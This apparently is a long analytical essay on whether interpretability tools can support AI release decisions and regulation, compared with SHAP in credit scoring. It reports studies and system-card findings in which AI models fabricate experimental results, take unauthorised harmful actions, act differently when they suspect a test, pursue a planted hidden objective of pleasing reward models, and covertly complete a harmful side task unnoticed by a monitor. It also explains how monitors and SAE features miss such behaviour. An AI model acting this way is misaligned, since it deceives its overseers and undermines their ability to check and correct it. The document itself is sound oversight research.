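The successor is a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. An overseer therefore gets sentences, which are easier to read than labels and numbers and probably easier to believe. But a description can contain enough information to rebuild the activation and still include a false phrase.

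Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes how a Claude-based investigator used the NLA to search transcripts for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one pattern, the model made something up and internally represented it as made up. For example, in a coding session where it couldn't run code, the model reported that one of its two strategies for a game "wins decisively" in its runs. The NLA described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". In other transcripts, the model seemed to have settled on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it, or to represent the user as having approved something they hadn't.

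Anthropic concluded that these patterns were consistent with earlier models and that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern. The analysis gives limited support for concluding that the model has no significant misalignment, because the investigator read only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. If the model had hidden its aims well enough to leave no outward trace, its transcripts would not have been in the sample, and even a perfect NLA would have missed those aims. All the activations also came from an early snapshot of the model, taken before training had finished. Both choices are acceptable for understanding known bad behaviour, and the findings look useful for that purpose.

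Nothing in Anthropic's published reasoning suggests that the white-box analysis affected the release. When it updated its risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that nothing in the alignment assessment, which includes the white-box work, implied more risk than Mythos 5 had posed. It kept its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". It had raised that rating from "very low" in August because of incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

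Anthropic also doesn't name a finding from the analysis that would have counted against release. If every model since last year shares a problem, showing that a new model is consistent with earlier ones won't reveal it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the company's marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low for Mythos 5.2. He wants Anthropic to say what higher score on its biological tests would have crossed the threshold. The same request would make sense for the white-box analysis. Without such a criterion, the analysis resembles a validation file in which no SHAP chart could have led to the model's rejection.

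A probe had a much clearer effect on what the public can use. Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, and Claude Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, for everyone else. According to Anthropic, a probe screens the activations on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a second classifier. The probe's result and the classifier's together determine whether the exchange is blocked. If it is, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. The safeguards triggered consistently across all the hacking tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, and it published no separate cyber results for Fable.

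The probe is a monitor, but here it also helps to support an absence claim, that Fable adds nothing to a hacker's abilities. People can see when this monitor fails, because testers try to get past it and users can notice when it blocks harmless work. Anthropic reports that it found no critical jailbreak (a way of defeating the safeguards), but says one is possible and admits that the classifiers still block some benign requests. There is no comparable test for the NLA's account of the model's motives.

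OpenAI's published case for GPT-6 Astra relies more on behaviour and on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", monitors the full record of what the model does, including its chain of thought, and can block internal use of a model based on an alignment evaluation. As evidence that Astra is its most aligned model, OpenAI cites a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. What OpenAI calls probes support some capability tests by identifying refusals, which OpenAI counts as successes so that a model can't look less capable by declining to answer.

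Seth and Sankarapu see Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks as typical of the largest labs and Anthropic as the exception. Most of the evidence on how internal methods are used in release decisions therefore comes from Anthropic, which also developed several of those methods.

### What the rules require, permit or ignore

The frontier rules do not appear to require anyone to look inside a model. Seth and Sankarapu checked two of the most important against the legal text: Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and California's SB-53. They classify both as accepting behavioural tests and documentation. Under SB-53, a developer must publish a transparency report describing how it assessed catastrophic risk, and must report critical incidents within 15 days. The developer itself vouches for the report, and no outside audit is required before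 launch.

On this reading, both laws allow a developer to include interpretability evidence, such as a probe result, in its report but don't require it. Seth and Sankarapu classify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as accepting only behavioural evidence, which would mean it ignores internal evidence. That classification is less certain than the other two because they relied on secondary sources for the code.

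Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for both the Californian law and the EU code, also bases its two tiers of cyber risk on what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a complete operation without human help. An assessor can apply these tiers without examining the model's activations.

Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, is the EU rule that comes closest to requiring interpretability. Seth and Sankarapu note that, on a permissive reading, a picture of which words the model attended to could satisfy it. SHAP spread under requirements much like this one. But Article 14 covers high-risk uses, and the duties specific to frontier models are in Article 55. For frontier models, the pressure to offer evidence from inside the model comes more from the claims developers want to make about risk than from demands for explanations.

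### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure how far such claims exceed what anyone can check. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, they compared the level of model access that the instrument's accepted evidence implicitly assumes with the level that independent verifiers can routinely get. From lowest to highest, the levels are querying the model, reading documents about it, seeing its activations, holding its full weights and training data, and privileged access by the state. An audit gap exists when the verifiers' level is lower than the assumed one.

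| Code | Meaning | Number of rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Verifiers can routinely check some claims and partly check others | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | Verifiers can check the claims partly, or under special access agreements | 16 | Article 55, the EU code of practice |
| Red | Checking needs access that verifiers do not have at scale | 3 | Articles 14, 16 and 43 of the EU AI Act; SB-53; the vetoed SB-1047 |
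| Not coded | | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

Singapore does best because its testing toolkit is limited to claims that tests can settle, such as robustness to specified inputs and measured bias. The toolkit doesn't provide a way to tell whether a model has hidden objectives either, which is why half of Singapore's code is amber.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly normative. Reading a law is mostly description, but deciding what access a verifier should ordinarily expect is a judgement. The coding is also less certain for the 17 rows they did not check against primary texts. They mention four red rows in the discussion, apparently because they counted SB-1047 twice, but the table has only three.

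Seth and Sankarapu's coding of SB-53 is a more serious problem. They record the same accepted evidence for SB-53 and Article 55, behavioural tests and documents, yet they code SB-53 red and Article 55 amber. They chose red because they think SB-53 assumes that developers can establish the absence of hidden objectives, which tests and documents cannot do. That is a gap between a claim and its evidence, whereas their definition concerns a gap in access. Whether this gap exists also depends on how one reads the statute. If SB-53 only requires developers to describe how they assessed the risk, an honest description of weak evidence complies with it.

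To check how much the disputed judgements matter, five amber rows were recoded as green for the claims that tests can settle. The claims about hidden properties still remained unverified. The inventory is therefore decent evidence that rules in many places accept evidence too weak for the strongest safety claims. It is much weaker evidence of how large the gap is in any one country.

### How frontier oversight differs from credit scoring

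Researchers can test a claim about a model's internals by changing those internals. For example, in some transcripts Mythos 5.1 seemed to choose a harmful action before reasoning about it. If the choice depends on activations that precede the reasoning, overwriting them should change the action, and editing the later reasoning should make little difference. No such test could settle the dispute over whether SHAP should credit an input the model doesn't use, because that dispute was about what SHAP values ought to mean.

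This makes it less dangerous to rely on internal evidence too early, provided that somebody runs the experiment. Anthropic reports readouts but no interventions in its account of the NLA findings. The contrast with credit is also smaller than it looks, because anyone who holds a credit model can change an input and rerun it, which Bilodeau and colleagues found more reliable than reading SHAP values. SHAP spread even though that option was always available.

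SHAP's critics needed only free software and a public dataset, and the first serious critique still took about two years. Few outsiders have enough access to a frontier model to even begin one. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days with it through an interface that displayed its reasoning. According to Anthropic, METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. None of this would have let METR rerun the NLA, and METR stated that it was not checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

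The UK's AI Security Institute gets deeper access to some models, but Seth and Sankarapu describe this access as voluntary. Written evidence can also be private. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its Mythos Preview risk report, partly to prevent misuse and partly to protect commercial information, and made it available to an internal stress-testing team. This makes premature reliance more dangerous, because an error can last until the developer notices it. The danger is slightly reduced because a developer who does notice can replace the method in months, without having to persuade dozens of banks.

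The most dangerous difference is that many of the important claims in frontier oversight are about what a model lacks. A loan refusal letter names factors that were supposedly present in the decision, and the applicant may know enough to dispute them. Over thousands of loans, the lender can also see how well the model predicts, though not how well SHAP explains it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". If the first half of that heading were wrong, customer complaints would not reveal it. Nor could anyone compare the claim with thousands of similar cases, since each model is more or less a separate case.

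A credit model also gives the same score whether or not a validator is watching, but a frontier model may behave differently when watched. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, a simulated user became heavily dependent on Mythos 5.1 over many months. The model responded well, repeatedly pointing the user towards friends and a therapist. The NLA described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example", although nobody had mentioned grading. In other transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model believed its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway, so awareness of a test does not always improve behaviour.

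A model's awareness that it is being tested does the most damage to behavioural tests, and a tool that detects this awareness is useful. But the awareness may also affect activations recorded during a test. A deception probe that flags nothing during a test might flag something when the same model is in ordinary use. Relying on interpretability too early is therefore more dangerous when all the internal evidence comes from tests. Running interpretability tools during ordinary use as well, as Anthropic does with its cyber probe, would reduce this danger.

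Finally, a lender who can't explain a complex model can go back to a scorecard, but no scorecard can do what Mythos 5.1 does. An overseer who rejects the evidence about such a model seems left to either approve it without evidence or give it up, and that pressure will make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

That makes premature reliance more dangerous, though the choice is rarely all or nothing. Anthropic already uses a simpler model, Opus 4.8, in place of Fable for risky requests. A developer can also restrict who uses a model or what it may do. Seth and Sankarapu discuss a broader approach called control, in which the developer designs the deployment to limit harm even if the model has bad aims. An overseer with these options doesn't have to accept a weak argument about the model's internals.

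### The cost of leaving internal evidence out

Most of these differences favour caution, and a regulator might conclude that internal evidence should stay out of release decisions until the methods mature. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. SHAP's history is mostly a warning about acting too early.

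The second mistake is serious because behavioural tests have their own validity problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In OpenAI's test of Astra, the fall from 48% to 0% is a large improvement if Astra took the task at face value, but a model that recognised the trap could also score 0%. OpenAI discusses in Astra's system card how evaluation awareness limits its alignment results.

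Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a partial substitute for internal evidence, and it may be getting weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to secretly complete a harmful side task while doing ordinary work on a Linux machine, with prompts chosen to bring out its best performance. The model succeeded without alerting the monitor in 13.9% of attempts when it reasoned at length first, and in 22% when it did not. The monitor could read the full transcript, including any reasoning. Anthropic does not think the model is significantly better at undermining oversight than Mythos Preview was at its release, partly because the company now uses a stronger monitor. Still, an overseer who rules out internal evidence relies on text that the model may be able to control.

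Internal evidence could still raise an overseer's confidence without improving their decisions, as some SHAP charts did in the fraud-review study. The risk is greater if the internal evidence comes from the same sessions as the behavioural evidence. An overseer who sees a clean test result and a reassuring NLA summary of that test may count two confirmations, although one misunderstanding about the test could have produced both. Behavioural evidence also remains useful, since the cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its risk rating.

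The case for admitting evidence from a model's internals is much stronger for alarms than for clean results. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a tool detects only 30% of hidden objectives but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless models. A clean result lowers that probability only slightly, to about 7%, while an alarm raises it to about 77%. Excluding the tool would therefore lose useful alarms, but the main danger of trusting it too early is that overseers would read too much into clean results.

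So an overseer could let internal evidence count against a model well before letting it count in the model's favour, but would need to know the tool's false-alarm rate. If the tool raised a false alarm on 10% of harmless models, an alarm would raise the estimated probability that the model is harmful only to 25%. Developers could also only lose by running the tool under this rule, so they might decide not to run it.

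## Sparse autoencoders as evidence

A trained SAE comes with a dictionary of features, a label for each feature, and scores meant to show how good the dictionary is, but no false-alarm rate. Researchers began testing those scores seriously in 2024. Their results suggest that an inactive feature should give an overseer almost no reassurance. An active feature is more useful, though mainly as a reason to investigate further.

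### From an activation to a label

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer vector *z*, which has one entry per feature and is nearly all zeros. The decoder tries to rebuild *x* by adding together a fixed direction for each active feature, scaled by how active the feature is. In the standard version, training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\Bigr],\qquad z=f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

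The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the entries of *z*. The SAE learns the *W*s and *b*s, and *f* sets negative entries to zero. The loss is averaged over many activations. A higher λ produces fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. As Barez and colleagues explain, the penalty also weakens features that are clearly present, so some newer SAEs drop it and keep only the *k* largest entries.

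In the main experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), each activation had 2,304 numbers and the dictionary had 73,728 features. About 160 of those features were active at a time in a typical run.

The first source of error is reconstruction. One of their fully trained SAEs accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations, and the loss gives no priority to whatever matters for safety in the other 15%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much reconstruction error hurts the detection of users with harmful intent. They trained one probe on raw activations and another on an SAE's reconstructions. The second probe's AUROC was only about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new kinds, including new jailbreaks.

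Labelling the features adds more error. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model write each label from up to 15 of the passages that most activated the feature. They then gave the label to a second language model and had it guess which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The labels for a fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

Some labels can still be badly wrong despite that average. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian examples almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The average also gives every feature equal weight. Smith and colleagues note that features active on a large share of words are often hard to interpret. An overseer who looks up the features active on a particular passage will therefore encounter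 hard-to-interpret ones more often than one would expect from the average.

### When a feature stays silent

The riskiest step is the overseer's inference from "the deception feature was inactive" to "there was no deception". This inference can be wrong even when the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations perfectly and the feature's label looks right.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed this with spelling, where the right answer is always known. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most words that begin with S. Anyone looking at its examples would label it "starts with S". But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A different feature, for variants of "short", was active instead.

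That second feature contained the missing information. When Chanin and colleagues switched it off, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell far more than when they switched off any other feature. Once they removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching it off made little difference. They call this problem feature absorption because the specific feature had absorbed the general one.

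The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "short" by adding two directions, one for starting with S and one for the word itself, which are at right angles and each have length 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a solution in which the "starts with S" feature does not activate on this word. The same can happen whenever a specific concept always comes with a more general one.

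Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, and no setting they tried eliminated it. They think their measurements underestimate it, because they counted only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and a single other feature had clearly replaced it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measurement to partial absorption. It gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that might be active on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

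Absorption could affect deception features as it does spelling features. Inventing a test result is a kind of deception, so an SAE might have one feature for deception in general and another for invented results. If the second has absorbed the first, the "deception" feature will not activate when a model invents results. The information is still in the dictionary, but an overseer would have to know to check the feature for invented results.

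A feature's inactivity can be misleading for reasons other than absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for the phrase "living room" that identified English sentences containing it with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase. A feature with an accurate label in English may therefore miss the same concept in another language, and a model that conceals information could presumably express it in unusual ways that the feature also misses.

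### Good scores without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high label score is evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. They took the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made versions that had learned nothing by replacing the weights with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the original and randomized models, labelled 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels.

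For the largest model, the scores from the random versions overlapped with those from the trained one. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each word's input with new random noise every time the word appeared. A 2023 study found that label scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones, but it tested only single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random networks when the models were small, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. That trend is a concern for using these scores on frontier models, which are larger still.

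The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about the words it reads, so an SAE can find a feature for one word that a label describes correctly. Features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words than those in random networks, which mostly responded to one or a few, but the label score didn't reflect this difference. A feature labelled "deception" could therefore have an excellent score even if it only tracks words such as "lie" and "fake".

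Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, which they call soft-frozen, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a known concept with a single feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of precise editing, such as changing a model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language Parisians speak.

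Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, but the soft-frozen directions aren't very random. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a direction learned in training. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. The SAEs with a completely fixed part did clearly worse on most tests. They explained about 60% of the variation instead of 85%, and scored roughly 0.6 on editing.

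The exception was picking out known concepts, where an SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE it was compared with. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. This should worry an overseer when a developer reports finding a "deception" feature by searching through an SAE's features.

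They also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, to test whether the SAEs could recover those directions. When every direction was equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of these three recovered only 3. The fourth, which keeps the *k* largest entries, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, the fourth recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

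The result depends on the set-up, since SAEs recovered nearly everything in an easier simulation by Heap and colleagues. But the bias towards common directions is bad for oversight, because a hidden objective that only occasionally affects a model's behaviour is the sort of thing an SAE would be most likely to leave out of its dictionary.

### SAEs against simpler tools

An SAE could have an imperfect dictionary and still be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had made the front page. They trained probes on SAE features and compared them with five standard classifiers trained on raw activations. For each dataset, they picked the best method on one set of examples and scored it on another, so that the final scores couldn't influence the choice. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods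 improved the score.

With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, where a small number of meaningful features might stop a probe from learning accidental patterns. They found no meaningful improvement with training sets that were very small, unbalanced or contained some wrong labels. When the test examples differed in kind from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

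One part of the study shows how easily a weak comparison can make a method look better than it is. SAE probes that used only the last token of each prompt beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the baselines a good way to use the whole prompt too. In their blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

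Smith and colleagues reached a similar result on a task closer to frontier oversight. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets with jailbreaks held out of training. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC above 0.999. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples well. Probes on about 20 features fit them well but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

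These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SAEs, whose main appeal is that they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might help a probe only slightly, and Smith and colleagues came to doubt their original argument that it should help.

SAEs did better at finding unexpected problems in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless prompts from harmful ones seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions while the harmful set contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data, which also helped the ordinary probes that later beat the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that many sentences in a standard grammar dataset were mislabeled. They later found the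 same errors with an ordinary classifier, so an SAE may not be necessary for this work, but both teams first noticed the problems by using one.

Better SAE designs have helped less than one would expect from their scores. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. The most promising response to absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that a small set of general features has to work without the specific ones. Smith and colleagues regard it as substantial progress. In the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, however, it was one of the three designs that missed more than 90% of the planted directions when some were rare.

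### The blind auditing game

The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from testing a whole investigation against a known answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it.

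The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies. Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for teams with interpretability tools, but in the same sentence they describe the losing team as the one "denied data access", which would be a different explanation for the result.

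The game doesn't show which of those explanations is right, because it compared teams that had both kinds of access with a team that had neither. Isolating the value of SAEs would require one team with the training data but no SAEs, and another with SAEs but no data. Data access may well have mattered more here than it would in a real audit, because the researchers planted the objective partly by training the model on texts about the graders' errors, and a team could find those texts by searching. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no such texts.

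The result is still impressive because the teams had to discover what was wrong with the model, not just confirm a suspicion, and SAEs were among the tools that helped them. But the game involved only one model, so it gives no detection rate and can't show how reassuring it would be if a search of another model found nothing.

### A shorter lag than SHAP's

SAEs faced serious tests much sooner than SHAP did. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a model with only 70 million parameters. In May 2024 Anthropic published SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 a month later.

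| Date | Event | Months since the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Anthropic publishes SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 |
| September 2024 | Chanin and colleagues describe absorption | 4 |
| January 2025 | Heap and colleagues test SAEs on random networks | 8 |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues compare SAEs with simple baselines | 9 |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind's team gives SAEs lower priority | 10 |
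| February 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues test partly random SAEs | 21 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes SAE evidence | 23 |

The first serious criticism of SAEs took four months to appear, compared with about two years for SHAP, and the main practical tests took less than a year. Some of the toughest tests came from people who had put a lot of work into SAEs. Smith and colleagues belonged to the team that had published the SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and two of them also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

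Google DeepMind also changed its practice quickly. Anthropic's system card included SAE evidence more than a year after the main tests, but Anthropic may still have learned from them. It used SAE features partly to monitor training transcripts, and the tests don't count against using SAEs to find leads. But the tests all used open models with about nine billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders can't repeat them on the SAE for Mythos Preview, so they can't tell whether its features have the same faults.

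### What an overseer can accept

SAE evidence can already support a claim that a transcript or a batch of training data deserves a closer look. The feature's label doesn't have to be right for this, because whoever follows up will read the text.

A feature's label and high score are not enough to show that the model represents a particular concept. The developer should also show that the feature is active when the concept appears in different words or another language, and inactive when the usual words appear without the concept. To claim that the concept influenced the model's behaviour, the developer also needs an intervention, like the one Chanin and colleagues made on "short". A successful intervention would be evidence of the feature's effect, but not of the whole dictionary's accuracy, since partly random SAEs can also pass editing tests.

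An inactive feature can't support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous property without a separate estimate of how often the feature misses that property. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) recommends checking a feature's recall, the share of real cases on which it is active, and using interventions to rule out absorption. But measuring recall requires labelled examples of the property, and anyone who has those can train an ordinary probe. Probes usually did better than SAEs in the direct comparisons.

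## Circuit tracing as evidence

An active SAE feature doesn't show how the model used it. Circuit tracing is meant to show this. An overseer who asks why a model refused a request would get a chain of steps, which looks much more like an explanation than a list of active features does.

### From a prompt to a graph

A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each word. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention layers and replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, the transcoder has a dictionary of features, but it learns to imitate what the MLPs compute instead of rebuilding activations. Each feature takes the model's state at one layer as input and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30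 million features.

In an 18-layer research model, the substitute with the largest transcoder predicted the same next word as the original in only 50% of cases, on prompts where the original's prediction was right but had a probability below 80%. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they trace. They measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, then add it back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right.

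With these parts fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here *aₛ* is the activation of the source feature *s*, *w* is the total strength of the direct routes from *s* to the target *t*, and *A* is the weight of the arrow from *s* to *t*. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. As with SHAP values, the sum is correct by construction, so it can't show whether the original model works that way.

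Pruning with the default settings then removes about 90% of the nodes and lowers the graph's completeness score by about 20%. For one acronym prompt, those settings left 55 nodes, while a looser threshold left 236. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. They also group related features by hand, because none of the automated methods they tried was good enough. Two careful analysts could therefore draw noticeably different diagrams of the same computation.

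### Testing the story on the original model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, one path ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Another ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

They tested this account by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is strong evidence that the model used a representation of the state on this prompt, since there would be no reason to expect "Sacramento" if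 the model were only recalling a memorised sentence about Dallas.

Some successful interventions are less informative. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct arrows, because the experiments and the graph use the same fixed weights. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. The effects on C and on the model's answer are the real test of the graph.

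They also tested the graphs more systematically, suppressing every feature in each graph across 20 prompts and comparing the effect on later features with the influence the graph implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another test, they disturbed the substitute and the original model in the same way. The two changed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short pieces of a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains, though an overseer would often want the whole chain.

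Researchers also have some freedom in how they run these tests. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values, not just zero, to change the answer, probably because the features captured only part of the mechanism. To limit this freedom, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects.

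### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample. A reader who sees one clear graph in a system card should therefore ask how many unclear ones the developer left out.

Error nodes are one reason tracing fails. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is worrying for oversight because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text, and the transcoder is likely to do worst on text unlike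 its training data.

Freezing the attention patterns causes a different kind of failure. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the model chose B, for 1945. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the list of options, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model used attention to find the right option, and the graph treats the attention patterns as fixed.

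The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive. An overseer would face the same difficulty if a model misbehaved because something had suppressed its usual caution.

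Transcoders share some of the faults of SAEs, including absorption, and can also oversimplify a mechanism. In one example, a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a long chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, while the cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it describes the wrong mechanism if the original model does use the chain. Lange and others argued in a 2026 post, cited in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that training rewards cross-layer transcoders for learning unfaithful circuits.

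### Activation patching and the choice of comparison

Researchers can also look for circuits without a transcoder, using activation patching. They need a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer, such as the Dallas prompt and the same prompt with Oakland. They run the model on the corrupted prompt but overwrite the activations of one component, *k*, with those from the clean run. Lan and colleagues give a typical score:

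$$\Delta_F(k)=F\bigl(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr)-F\bigl(M(x_{\text{corr}})\bigr)$$

*M* is the model, *x*_corr is the corrupted prompt, and *F* measures the answer, for instance by how strongly the model favours Austin over Sacramento. A high score suggests the component carries information that matters for the answer.

The information the method picks out depends on the corrupted prompt. Replacing Dallas with Oakland identifies components that carry the state. Keeping Dallas but asking for the state's largest city would identify components that carry the request for a capital. Both results can be correct, but "this component is important for the answer" is ambiguous unless the researcher states which prompts were compared. SHAP has the same problem because its attributions depend on what replaces an absent feature. Corruption can also produce activations that never occur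 when the model is used normally, much as replacing features independently in SHAP creates applicants who could not exist.

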